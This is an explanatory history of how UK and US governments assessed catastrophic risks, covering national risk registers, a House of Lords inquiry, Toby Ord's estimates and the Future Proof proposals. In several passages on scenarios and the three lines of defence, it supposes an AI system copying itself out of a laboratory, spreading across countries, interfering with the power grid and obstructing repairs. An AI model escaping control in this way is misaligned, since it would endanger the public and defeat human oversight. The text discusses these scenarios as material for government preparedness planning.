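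The choice of scenario can also make the score for a familiar danger misleading. In 2017 officials had separate scenarios for pandemic influenza, with 20,000 to 750,000 deaths, and for emerging infectious diseases, with up to 100. COVID-19 belonged to the second group, and 100 deaths would fall only in the middle band of the 2020 scale. By 18 November 2021, according to the House of Lords, 166,730 people in the UK had died with COVID-19 recorded as a cause of death.

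### Studies of national risk assessments

In *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*, Boyd and Wilson concluded that national risk assessments in general leave out almost all of the largest risks, and that officials do not justify or explain important assumptions. In a summary for the effective altruism community, they added that the assessment process often excludes low-probability risks.

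They used a demonstration set of risks to show how a ranking depends on four choices:

- The time horizon. A danger that is negligible over two years may be serious over thirty.
- The discount rate, which makes harm count for less the later it happens. At 3 percent a year, 1,000 deaths fifty years from now count as about 230 today.
- The scenario. An infectious disease that kills 100 people ranks far below one that kills 100,000.
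- The decision rule, meaning how officials turn likelihood and impact into an order of priority.

Boyd and Wilson then assessed global catastrophic and existential risks using large discount rates and counting only harm to people alive at the time. Both assumptions should make these risks look less important, but the risks still appeared to deserve far more attention than their absence from national registers would suggest. This answers the common objection that catastrophic risks seem important only if one counts the billions of people who might live in the future. The argument still requires estimates of probability, and Boyd and Wilson stress how uncertain such assessments are.

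Boyd and Wilson (2021) concluded that New Zealand, where they live, had not properly addressed global catastrophes or existential threats in its work on reducing risk. They proposed a central, non-partisan body to anticipate such dangers and coordinate the response. In August 2025, *New government document on hazards*, by Wilson, Kerr and Boyd, welcomed a government draft that covered earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanoes, severe weather and solar storms, but criticised it for neglecting global catastrophic risks, including AI. The hazards in the draft all have a long physical record for scientists to study, which AI lacks.

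### AI becomes a chronic risk

The UK's next register came out in August 2023, eight months after ChatGPT. Tech Monitor reported that AI featured in it for the first time, although the sentence from 2020 had already mentioned it. The government now presented AI as a risk. According to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*, officials warned that advances in AI could lead to harmful misinformation and disinformation or make the UK economy less competitive.

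The UK's 2023 National Risk Register had grown to 89 acute risks, but AI was not one of them. The Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security* (2023) lists AI separately as a chronic risk, along with climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. The register was longer partly because the government had become more open. *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, notes that many of the risks had previously appeared only in the confidential assessment.

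In July 2025 the UK government published a separate document on chronic risks, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 of them under seven themes, including technology and cybersecurity. Its threats include cybercrime that uses AI and the concentration of technology in a few companies, both of which MLex's *UK data, AI, finance sectors face heightened ‘chronic risks,’ government report says* (2025) highlighted.

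The Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science's *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes itself as a resource for planners and policymakers, while the register "remains the government's principal risk assessment for acute risks". The analysis gives departments a reason to consider AI in long-term policy. Departments have to do more about an acute risk, because it comes with a worst-case scenario, a score and a lead department responsible for the plans. A department could follow the advice on chronic risks by discussing AI in a strategy paper, without deciding who would switch off a dangerous system or how hospitals would manage in the meantime.

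The label also affects which AI dangers officials think about. Disinformation and a loss of competitiveness build up over years, but people could lose control of an AI system on a particular day, for example if it copied itself out of a laboratory and began interfering with the power grid. That would be an acute risk, and planners would need a scenario to rehearse. They could write one even without past cases. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) has an entry for a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies, although no country has ever started a nuclear war by mistake.

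The UK government gives more central attention to the risks it calls catastrophic. In a June 2025 update on its response to the COVID-19 inquiry, it reported that the Cabinet Office and lead departments had strengthened the governance of each of these risks. They co-chaired boards for some of them and could refer problems to a committee of the National Security Council. The government agreed that pandemics and national power failures, which affect the whole country at once, needed stronger central direction. An uncontrolled AI could also affect the whole country at once, but officials would have to recognise it as a possible emergency before it received the same direction.

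In a 2024 answer to a parliamentary question, recorded by Parallel Parliament, the science department said its Central AI Risk Function kept a separate AI risk register and was responsible for how the government identified, assessed and prepared for AI risks. The department promised to begin publishing the register from spring 2024. Specialists could assess AI better in a separate register than in a general list of emergencies, but the separation makes it harder to compare AI with pandemics and power failures when departments compete for money.

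In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the Cabinet Office whether it would include scenarios for losing control of AI in the next National Risk Register.

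## The House of Lords inquiry on extreme risks

Two Cambridge researchers told a House of Lords committee studying how the UK prepares for extreme risks that the government's risk assessment dealt badly with AI. In its December 2021 report, the committee agreed with much of their criticism of secrecy and short time horizons, but it did not make AI one of its case studies.

### The committee and its members

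The House of Lords appointed the committee on 15 October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, to consider how the UK assesses and plans for "disruptive national hazards". The committee questioned 85 witnesses in 29 sessions between November 2020 and June 2021, and received 99 written submissions.

Several committee members already knew the arguments about AI. Martin Rees, an astronomer, had co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary, was a visiting researcher there. Tim Clement-Jones had worked on earlier Lords reports about AI. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, Clement-Jones (2023) recalled hoping, when he joined, that the committee would tackle extreme and existential risks, particularly from technologies such as AI.

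The committee also heard from two researchers at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, Piers Millett and Cassidy Nelson, but they were biosecurity specialists. Millett said that senior policymakers had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea that a disease could still kill millions of people. If officials doubted this even though pandemics had killed millions before, they were unlikely to accept more readily that AI could cause a catastrophe.

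In June 2021 the government let members of the House of Lords committee read a restricted version of its classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The committee used it to check its conclusions and privately advised ministers on changes. It thought much of the information did not need to be secret but disclosed none of it, including whether officials had considered AI.

### AI as the new steam engine

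Members had not yet seen the document when they held their hearing on technology on 13 January 2021. According to the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), there were four witnesses:

- Stephen Cave, director of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence
- Simon Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk
- Caroline Gorski, who ran a data analytics business at Rolls-Royce
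- John Thornhill, innovation editor of the *Financial Times*

Cave thought it was a mistake to list AI as a single risk alongside flooding. He asked members to imagine a committee considering the risks of the steam engine 200 years earlier. It might have written rules to stop engines exploding or workers catching their hands in the gears, but it would have missed the industrialisation of warfare, rapid urbanisation, a new working class, and the rise of communism and fascism. He argued that AI was a similarly general technology and would affect many risks.

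He also complained that officials mixed effects, such as a flooded country, with the many possible causes of bad outcomes, such as a cyber attack. He suggested that officials choose a small number of outcomes to avoid, such as civil unrest, the collapse of critical infrastructure or the failure of the democratic process, and ask what would make each more likely. For civil unrest, they might consider online disinformation together with driverless lorries that put millions of people out of work.

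The existing method could miss small increases in many risks at once. Suppose that ten unrelated emergencies each have a 3 percent chance of happening within the next few years, and that AI raises each chance to 4 percent. On the government's scale, an extra point for likelihood means that a risk is ten times as likely, so all ten scores could stay the same. But the chance of at least one emergency would rise from about 26 percent to about 34 percent.

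Cave's method could reveal that increase, but it would make it less clear who was responsible. Cave himself said it was crucial for one department to be responsible for each risk. If several departments studied how AI might contribute to a power failure, each could assume that another was dealing with the AI. He thought the Cabinet Office could coordinate them under existing arrangements, although its emergency planners had no power to audit what departments did.

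The steam engine is a good comparison for AI that people use as a tool, but it is less helpful for the danger that Bostrom and Häggström described, because steam engines don't pursue goals or try to avoid being switched off. Officials using Cave's method could include loss of control among the causes of an infrastructure collapse, but only if someone had already thought of it.

### A security approach to risk

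Beard's criticisms were of the NSRA itself, which had a background in national security. Beard told the House of Lords committee that this affected the assessment in four ways:

- Officials considered only the immediate future, although some technologies require action long before they do the most harm.
- They treated risks as events that come from outside.
- They studied risks separately and gave a lot of attention to attacks, some to accidents and very little to systemic risks, which arise from the way that whole systems work.
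- They classified the document, so outside researchers could not review it as they would review academic work.

All four habits would make it harder to notice that people might lose control of an AI system. The danger might be years away, it would come from the developers' own work rather than an enemy, and most people who understood it worked outside government.

Beard gave two examples of the consequences. When the Ministry of Defence bought new technologies, it assessed their risks only under current conditions and not how they would interact with whatever else existed in ten, twenty or thirty years. The national biosecurity strategy had recommended general defences against disease, such as better laboratories and stocks of protective equipment, but officials followed the NSRA and concentrated on influenza.

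The second example also supports Cave's argument, because a laboratory that can test for many diseases is useful even if officials guess wrong about which one will arrive.

### What members asked about AI

Most of the later questions were about AI that already existed. Gorski described the Aletheia Framework, a set of checks that Rolls-Royce had published the month before. The company had used AI to monitor jet engines since about 1999, and it developed the framework when it wanted robots to inspect engine parts. It needed to trust the robots at least as much as its human inspectors.

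Gorski distinguished trustworthiness from fairness and safety. She called a system trustworthy if it behaves as its developers expect throughout its life. They control its inputs, work out what the outputs should be and keep checking for drift, a gradual change in the behaviour of a system that continues to learn. She warned that a trustworthy system could still do "appalling things" if its developers had programmed it to.

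That is part of the alignment problem, because a system can reliably pursue a bad goal. But her checks depend on developers knowing what the right output looks like. They can know this for an engine part that a person could also inspect, but it would be much harder to know if the system were better than its makers at its task.

Cave reported a survey of about 1,000 people, carried out with the BBC, that asked how they would describe AI to a friend. About 40 percent gave a fairly accurate answer, 25 percent mentioned robots, and 12 percent gave an emotional response such as "Scary robots". He worried that people who trusted AI too much could be manipulated, and that those who feared it too much might reject better medical diagnosis.

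Thornhill then made the hearing's only reference to existential risk from AI. He said experts disagreed widely about it, with Stuart Russell, who had briefed JASON in 2016, at one end and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at the other. He was making a point about journalism and gave neither man's reasons, so his testimony reached only the second of the six steps. He had also tried GPT-3, but his concern was that people could use its plausible text to spread disinformation.

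Rees asked whether AI would make cyber attacks worse. Beard replied that both attackers and defenders were already using it, and that AI was getting better at deceiving people, who were often the weakest point in a computer system's defences. No member asked how people might lose control of AI, even though Rees, Browne and Clement-Jones all had an interest in long-term risks.

When David Willetts asked about horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change, Beard warned against exaggerated claims for it. Some trained forecasters could make very good predictions about a year ahead, but there was no real evidence that anyone was better than others beyond that. Beard recommended bringing together people with very different knowledge and using a structured, transparent process to reach a common judgement. Thornhill added that forecasts often became unreliable once experts considered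 how two technologies might combine.

At the end, each witness offered one recommendation. Beard wanted engineers to regard safety as part of building AI. Beard's father had built bridges and never felt the need to call them "non-collapsing bridges". The AAAI held a similar view in 2016, and Andrew Critch's objection about bridges applies here too.

Beard's centre also sent the committee written evidence, *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee*, in which its researchers explained how they defined global catastrophic and existential risks. They stressed that extreme risks depend on their political, technological and environmental setting and raise questions of global justice. They also went beyond the committee's questions to describe tools for foresight, policy, resilience and governance, and the UK's role in managing risks globally. The abstract does not single out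 AI or any other technology.

### What survived in the report

The committee used much of the technology hearing in *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, but mostly on subjects other than AI. Thornhill had described Sweden's "total defence", under which government agencies, companies and the central bank rehearse for emergencies together. The committee cited it as a model and recommended a regular public brochure on preparedness, based on a Swedish one. It also quoted Beard on foresight and the centre's submission on the need for international agreements.

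The introduction lists AI among the specific risks on which the committee had heard evidence. According to a later passage on international cooperation, all four technology witnesses highlighted the value of international efforts on AI. This simplifies what they said. Cave told members that the UK could do most of the necessary work at home, and Thornhill mentioned readers who had told him that multilateralism was dead.

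The report has eleven boxes for definitions, organisations and case studies, and none is devoted to AI. The case studies include climate change, severe space weather, biological attacks, COVID-19, the Eyjafjallajökull eruption and an incident at a reservoir.

The House of Lords committee's box on space weather describes in detail a disaster that nobody alive had experienced. A severe solar storm could damage transformers that would take weeks or months to repair, and cut off the satellite navigation that the emergency services rely on. The UK would probably have about 12 hours' notice, but would learn how badly it would be hit only 15 to 30 minutes before the storm arrived. The northern lights might be bright enough to read by. Engineers and space scientists had already worked out most of this scenario, but no witness at the technology hearing gave members a comparable one for AI.

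In its summary, the committee named the "malicious deployment" of technology as a growing threat. Like the European Commission's think tank and UNICRI, it emphasised misuse rather than loss of control.

The committee's main answer to unpredictable dangers was for the government to rely less on forecasting individual risks and to build society's general resilience to many kinds of shock. Spare equipment, trained volunteers and good communication would help in a blackout whether the cause was a storm, an enemy attack or a faulty AI system. They would be less useful if an AI system was still interfering with repairs, and they could not help after human extinction. People would have to prevent such disasters, which would require studying the specific danger.

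### An office for neglected risks

The inquiry recommended an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. Of its recommendations, this one might have helped most with AI. The office's staff would audit the UK's preparations, commission research and form expert groups on particular subjects. If no department had taken responsibility for AI, they could still have commissioned a study of how people might lose control of it.

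Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, argued that a new minister would not be enough, because the minister would have to persuade the Treasury to spend money on something that was not happening instead of on current problems. The House of Lords committee agreed that neither a new minister nor a new agency would solve this problem alone, so it also asked for a spending target for resilience, linked to the office's work.

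An independent office could still have ignored AI, as other independent bodies had. But it would have had outside experts on a standing council and could have published an assessment that ministers found inconvenient.

### How far ahead to look

Roger Hargreaves, who led the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team, defended the NSRA's two-year window. He argued that officials could describe a risk in more detail over a short period and were less certain how it would develop after that. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

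An example shows why the length of the window matters. Suppose a disaster cannot happen in the next five years but has a 1 percent chance in each year after that. Officials know this and revise their assessment every two years.

| Period assessed | Chance of disaster in today's assessment | Warning before the danger begins |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0 | One year |
| Five years | 0 | Three years |
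| Fifteen years | About 9.6 percent | At least five years |

The fifteen-year figure covers ten dangerous years, each with a 1 percent chance of disaster, for a combined chance of about 9.6 percent. Extending the period from two years to five would still give a score of zero today, but officials would get two more years of warning. That might be enough time to build up a stockpile, but probably not to train specialist inspectors, pass a law and negotiate an agreement with other countries.

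As Hargreaves objects, nobody in 2021 knew when a dangerous AI system might appear or how likely a disaster would then be. The objection has some force, because an honest fifteen-year estimate for AI would have been a wide range, of little use for deciding whether AI should rank above or below flooding. But ministers would still have learned from it that the question was open and worth some research, whereas a two-year assessment could leave AI out without anyone having to explain why.

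Even with a longer window, officials would still have picked one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, which is a problem for AI because the most likely outcome and the worst possible one are very far apart. A hospital that has practised for a faulty scheduling program would not be ready for an AI system that had copied itself onto computers in several countries. Officials could have written several scenarios for AI, including one on loss of control, without claiming that the most extreme was the most likely.

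COVID-19 had shown the danger of preparing for only one version of a risk. Letwin told the committee that the government had paid "monomaniacal attention" to pandemic influenza. In 2016, officials had rehearsed for a large outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. That exercise raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment that became important four years later, but officials continued to base their plans on influenza.

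Officials could also have assessed how vulnerable the country was, instead of relying heavily on likelihood. The House of Lords committee warned that scores for likelihood and impact could create false confidence and mislead the government about its priorities. For AI, vulnerability is easier to investigate than likelihood. Without predicting when AGI will arrive, an official could find out who has the authority to shut down a data centre, or how long a hospital can work without its computer network. Vulnerability alone is a poor guide to spending, because a country is vulnerable to many things that will never happen. Assessing vulnerability would be most useful alongside a rough estimate of likelihood.

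### The government's reply

The government published the UK Government Resilience Framework, its new strategy for dealing with emergencies, in December 2022. The Lords debated the committee's report on 12 January 2023, six weeks after the release of ChatGPT.

Clement-Jones told the House that the government's planning was inadequate for "generational risks", and gave climate change and AGI as examples. He added that it had failed even over the medium term. He welcomed much of the framework but doubted that the new head of resilience would have any power to challenge departments. He also asked why the government had not committed to looking more than five years ahead.

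Lucy Neville-Rolfe, the Cabinet Office minister, said the government had accepted nearly all of the committee's recommendations in whole or in part. Officials had completed a new classified assessment with much more outside criticism than before, and had drawn on a review by the Royal Academy of Engineering. The government had created a resilience directorate and was setting up a National Security Council subcommittee on resilience to replace one it had suspended in 2019. It had decided against an independent office.

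Clement-Jones interrupted Neville-Rolfe to ask again about the five-year limit. She agreed that the main focus was on the next five years and offered to discuss it with him later. She sympathised with his point, since extreme risks would not necessarily "arrive tomorrow", but a risk like the one in the table would still have scored zero.

She listed AI with climate change as a chronic risk, which she said needed a different kind of response from flooding or terrorism. Cave had also argued that AI should not be grouped with flooding, but he had wanted officials to work out how it could make other emergencies more likely, so that departments planning for a power failure or civil unrest would take AI into account.

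## Existential-risk researchers and the UK government, 2020–2022

Several members of the House of Lords committee and some of its witnesses had links to a small network of researchers in Oxford, Cambridge and London who studied threats to human survival. Between 2020 and 2022, the network gave the UK government costed proposals for preparing for extreme risks, including AI. The government included a sentence on AGI in its 2021 AI strategy but rejected the network's most ambitious proposal, an independent check on how departments manage such risks.

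### Who they were

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford supplied much of the theory. One of its philosophers, Toby Ord, wanted governments to treat human extinction as a practical policy problem. Rees set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The centre did research and advised politicians.

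Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, two former civil servants, co-founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience to connect academics like these with policymakers. Dannreuther had worked in seven government departments.

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations wanted Parliament to consider people not yet born. Any MP or peer can join such a group, which has no formal powers and receives no public money. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, this one grew out of a student research project in Cambridge on how other countries represent future generations. In July 2018 it held an event in Parliament on how to make AI safe for humans. Sam Hilton, another former civil servant, began running it with Caroline Baylon in 2019. *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) gives its membership as 108 by June 2021 and its costs over 13 months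 as £63,500.

### Ord's one in ten

Ord published *The Precipice* in March 2020, the month of the UK's first COVID-19 lockdown. He argued that since the atomic bomb, people have been a greater danger to humanity than nature is, and that the danger will grow with technology unless governments act. Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, repeated the book's estimates for officials. They give the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years:

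| Cause | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural causes together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total, including causes not listed here | 1 in 6 |

AI therefore accounts for more than half of the total. Ord thought there was about a 50 percent chance that someone would build AI more capable than people within the century, roughly in line with surveys of researchers. If that happened, he put the chance of people permanently losing control of their future at about one in five, which made the overall risk about one in ten. No survey evidence supported the second estimate, which was his own judgement of how hard it would be to align such a system.

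The main objection is that nobody knows enough to give such numbers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an essay from the effective altruism community, asks whether Ord implied more precision than he should have. It suggests that even after much research, people might reasonably still be unsure whether the right figure is ten or a hundred times lower. It also asks which catastrophes count as "unaligned AI".

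Ord had anticipated part of this in the book, where he wrote that his figures showed only the rough size of each risk and could easily be three times too high or too low. He gave numbers anyway because readers interpret words such as "serious" or "unlikely" very differently. This is a good reason to publish an estimate, but it doesn't justify his margin of error. For AI, a factor of three gives a range from 1 in 30 to 3 in 10, which is narrow for a judgement about machines that did not exist.

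The dispute over Ord's estimate matters less to a government than to a philosopher, because even a much lower estimate could meet the threshold for a national risk register. If his estimate were a hundred times too high, the chance of catastrophe from AI would be 1 in 1,000 over the century. Spread evenly, that is 1 in 20,000 in each five-year period, which just meets the 2017 National Risk Register's threshold for accidents. In practice the danger would be concentrated in the years after very capable AI arrived, so an official who thought such AI was decades away could still have left the risk out of the register.

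### What they asked for

Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021), in *Future Proof*, gave the government a list of actions for the following twelve months. They argued that COVID-19 had made the public willing to prepare for disasters, but that this would not last. Eight specialists wrote parts of the report, which also covered biological threats. These are its recommendations on AI and on managing risk:

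| Recommendation | Annual cost | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and forecast progress in AI | £600,000 | The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Alan Turing Institute or a new body |
| Bring AI experts into government and Parliament | £1.5 million | A fellowship scheme, plus new posts in departments |
| Keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons | Not given | Ministry of Defence |
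| Test the security and safety of AI systems throughout their lives | £200,000 | New government AI bodies and the armed forces |
| Change the official definition of lethal autonomous weapons | Not given | Ministry of Defence |
| Regulate the safety of military software | £5 million | A new Defence Software Safety Authority |
| Provide free computing for AI safety research and socially useful AI | £35 million | A new fund |
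| Spend more on AI safety research | Not given | The Alan Turing Institute, the research agency ARIA or a centre at Southampton |
| Reform risk assessment and appoint a Chief Risk Officer | £8.3 million | Departments, a central office and an independent institute |
| Employ a team to look for weaknesses in government plans | £800,000 | Experts with security clearance |
| Give more weight to future harm when appraising policies | Not given | The Treasury |
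| Improve long-term forecasting | Not given | Possibly Cosmic Bazaar, the civil service's forecasting platform |
| Work out how to protect the electricity grid | Not given | Not specified |
| Lead an international effort, including a treaty on risks to humanity's future | Not given | Ministers and diplomats |

The items with a price come to about £51 million a year, two-thirds of it for the computing fund. Ord and colleagues wanted the fund because academics could no longer afford the computers that leading AI research required. The monitoring was much cheaper, as Ord's working paper budgeted for only six specialists, at £95,000 each, to follow AI research around the world.

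The defence proposals were the most specific. The Ministry of Defence called a weapon autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". Ord and colleagues pointed out that no weapon in development anywhere could do this, so the definition was almost meaningless and made it hard to talk to other governments. They thought AI would increase the risk of an accidental nuclear launch without comparable benefits. They also wanted Britain to promise not to carry out cyber operations against other countries' nuclear command systems.

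*Future Proof* gives surprisingly little space to loss of control, given Ord's estimate. The AI chapter begins with misuse, accidents and harm to society from AI that already existed. It then cites a survey in which the median scientist expected human-level AI by 2040, and says in one sentence that such a system would be an extreme risk if its goals conflicted with human ones. The report includes Ord's total of one in six but omits his one in ten for AI. The recommendation on safety research comes closest to the problem. It proposes work on getting systems to learn the intended goal, keeping them reliable in unfamiliar situations, understanding how they work inside, and proving that they are safe.

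This may have been tactical. In their report on the parliamentary group, Brian and Hilton advised other campaigners to push on "doors that will open if pushed", and a minister in 2021 could accept a proposal about drones more easily than one about extinction. But as a result, *Future Proof* did not give emergency planners the scenario they lacked. It covered the third of the six steps, explaining why officials should worry about AGI, and then moved straight to budgets.

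### Three lines of defence

The £8.3 million proposal was Ord's own, and he borrowed it from banks and other companies. In a bank, the traders who take a risk are responsible for managing it. A separate risk department checks them, and auditors check both. For government, Ord proposed:

1. Eight small units inside departments, each responsible for one kind of extreme risk or for a related task such as research. The AI unit would have had three officials, cost £260,000 a year and belonged to the business department.
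2. A Chief Risk Officer with a staff of ten, who could assign risks to ministers and hold them to account for their plans.
3. An independent National Extreme Risks Institute with a staff of 13, to audit the government's work and study risks that no minister was responsible for.

Suppose the AI unit writes a plan for a company losing control of a powerful model. Under the plan, the company calls the government, which orders it to switch off its computers. The Chief Risk Officer finds that no law allows the government to give that order and tells the business secretary to fix this. The institute then runs an exercise in which the company hides the problem for a week. The plan fails because it depended on the company's call, and the institute tells Parliament.

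These three lines would have cost £4.12 million a year, and Ord set aside another £4.14 million for the officer's first projects. The officer would have had the power to hold departments to account for weak plans, which the Civil Contingencies Secretariat lacked. The first line is the model's weak point because the business department was also responsible for helping the AI industry grow. Three junior or middle-ranking officials there might have struggled to warn against something their colleagues were promoting.

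Ord and colleagues acknowledged that critics might see the structure as another government silo. They replied that having no one to hold responsible was a bigger problem than a lack of coordination. As a cheaper option, they suggested giving the audit work to the National Audit Office, although its auditors would not have had the institute's expertise.

### What the government did with it

Official documents from 2021 and 2022 contain many things the network had asked for, but it is harder to say how many were included because of the network.

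| Proposal | Official text | Outcome | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review how officials assess unlikely and uncertain risks | Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, March 2021 | A review, followed by a new classified risk assessment | Good: an official thanked Hilton in writing |
| Monitor AI and prepare for unaligned AGI | National AI Strategy, September 2021 | The Office for AI received the job of coordinating work on long-term risk | Similar content only |
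| Build extreme risks into resilience planning, under a Chief Risk Officer | Consultation on resilience, July 2021 | A head of resilience, but no independent office | A minister mentioned the Oxford and Cambridge institutes |
| Protect the interests of future generations by law | Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, May 2021 | Never became law | Good for the bill's existence |

The Integrated Review is the best-documented case. Hilton and Baylon wrote a paper on what the UK could learn from COVID-19 about managing risk. In November 2020 Cabinet Office staff told them privately that the government would review its methods, and the promise became public in March 2021. The deputy national security adviser then wrote to Hilton that his work had contributed. Hilton and his colleague still thought the review had about a one in three chance of happening without them, because it had been suspiciously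 easy to get. That estimate may be too low, since COVID-19 had given officials an obvious reason to re-examine their methods.

The case that the researchers influenced the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is weaker. The strategy came out on 22 September, less than four months after *Future Proof*. In it, the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". It also promised to monitor AI progress more precisely and to evaluate technical expertise in government, both of which Ord and colleagues had recommended.

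The government's AI strategy was not the network's idea. The University of Birmingham traces it to a 2017 report on the AI industry and a later roadmap from the government's AI Council. When *Future Proof* appeared, Mercer noted in a Future of Humanity Institute press release that the government had already committed to an AI strategy. The network could have influenced the wording, but no letter or minute shows that it did. Ord and colleagues also wanted computers for safety research, whereas the government intended the strategy's computing review to establish what the country needed for "innovation, commercialisation and deployment".

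On its own, the sentence about AGI is only a mention, but the task for the Office for AI amounts to a weak form of the sixth step. Officials had to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks, though they had no scenario, likelihood or deadline to work with.

Penny Mordaunt, the Cabinet Office minister, mentioned the Oxford and Cambridge institutes when she launched the resilience consultation. Brian and Hilton thought she had also borrowed themes from *Future Proof*, but they considered their own group's role unclear and probably small. In February 2022, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer (2022) made another attempt to influence the government with *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy*, which suggested annual meetings of Chief Risk Officers from around the world, and arrangements with countries such as Australia and Japan that could lead to a treaty.

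The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill would have created a commissioner to represent people not yet born and required ministers to assess how new policies would affect them. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* reports that the bill's sponsor, John Bird, founder of *The Big Issue* magazine, told the university his campaign would not have started without the Cambridge centre. The university had a reason to collect generous testimonials because it was submitting evidence of its impact to a national research assessment, but Bird had much less reason to exaggerate the centre's role. Only three peers spoke against the bill, but the Attorney General's office said existing arrangements were sufficient, and bills from individual peers rarely become law without government support.

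### Access, and the case against it

The network reached ministers mainly through people who already had access. Rees and Browne, the House of Lords committee members with ties to the Cambridge centre, endorsed *Future Proof*, as did Letwin, who had given evidence to the committee. Ord had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. The parliamentary group's staff drafted articles and speaking notes for MPs, including part of a speech in which Wera Hobhouse called for a national risk assessment covering 25 years.

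Private donors provided almost all the money. The APPG for Future Generations listed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as its funders in 2019–20. Tallinn, who had co-founded the Cambridge centre, was a major donor through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Critics worry that a few wealthy donors and like-minded researchers can decide which dangers a government thinks about. *Democratising Risk*, by researchers who had worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, argued that the field's policy recommendations needed more democratic input. Sam Hilton later supplied some evidence for the critics' worry when he wrote that the parliamentary group's sessions followed its members' interests but also matched his own, and that its topics changed a good deal when Baylon took over.

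The group replied that it did not lobby. It offered help to parliamentarians of every party, and they decided what to do with it. Its budget was also tiny, and ministers turned down much of what the network wanted. The outcomes support this defence, since a network with excessive power over the government would have got the Chief Risk Officer it wanted.

A narrower version of the criticism holds up better: a minister's adviser could have counted several sources as independent when they rested largely on one piece of work. Hilton co-wrote the Cambridge paper on risk management, ran the parliamentary group that launched it, and wrote the risk chapter of *Future Proof*, which the group also launched. Ord used extracts from the same paper as evidence for his three lines of defence. The group's own figures also need care. Brian and Hilton wrote in one place that more than 32 parliamentarians attended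 the launch of the risk paper, but their detailed count gives 23, plus nine officials and parliamentary staff.

The National Extreme Risks Institute might have made the government less reliant on this network. But in Ord's design, it would have employed a head of fundraising and raised its own money, so it could have depended on the same donors. *Future Proof* improved on this design by preferring an endowment and proposing that the institute answer to Parliament.

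### After 2022

The AI proposals fared better than those on risk management. In November 2023 the government set up an AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models and study how to make them safe. This went well beyond the monitoring, expertise and research that *Future Proof* had asked for. ChatGPT is a more likely cause than the report, published two years earlier, but the network supplied some of the institute's staff. Jade Leung, who had contributed to the AI chapter while working at OpenAI, became its chief technology officer. The government also paid for new supercomputers for AI researchers, though not only for safety work.

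The defence proposals had mixed results. In 2022 Britain joined the United States and France in promising to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a narrower commitment than keeping AI out of the whole nuclear command system. In 2024 it declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons.

Hilton found that by December 2025 the government had noticeably improved its risk assessment and made some improvements to accountability for risks. He called the changes to how the UK handles extreme risks "incremental, although not transformative", but acknowledged that some of the work might be secret. The independent institute and treaty that Ord proposed, and the UK commissioner that Bird proposed, still do not exist, and the head of resilience has less power than the Chief Risk Officer Ord had in mind.

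The network proved fragile. The parliamentary group lost its official registration in March 2024 because Baylon had a family emergency and there was no money to pay a replacement. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute the following month. When the group returned in November 2025, other organisations had taken over much of the follow-up. Hilton concluded that he might have achieved more by working on specific dangers than by trying to improve how government works in general.

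## The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022

In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on dangers to civilisation every ten years and to plan how the government would look after the public in a catastrophe. The first assessment, prepared in 2024, included AI but did not estimate how likely it was to cause a disaster.

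### How the bill became law

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, and Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced the bill on 23 June 2022. Peters chaired the Senate's homeland security committee and Portman was its senior Republican. The committee approved an amended version by voice vote on 3 August. An identical House bill went to a subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *US SB4488* (2022).

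Portman argued mainly from COVID-19, which he said had revealed "deadly risks over the horizon for which we are not prepared", but he also mentioned runaway uses of AI. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' press release quoting him, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared for Catastrophic*, lists "AI systems gone awry" alongside new diseases, supervolcanoes and solar flares. Outside Congress, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* supported the bill on the grounds that governments seemed "woefully unprepared" for major disasters.

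*Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' formal explanation of the bill, describes the danger from AI more narrowly, as people abusing it. It also cites the passage of Global Trends 2040 that mentions runaway AI. Senators thus argued for a law using a report by the National Intelligence Council, which could not recommend policy itself.

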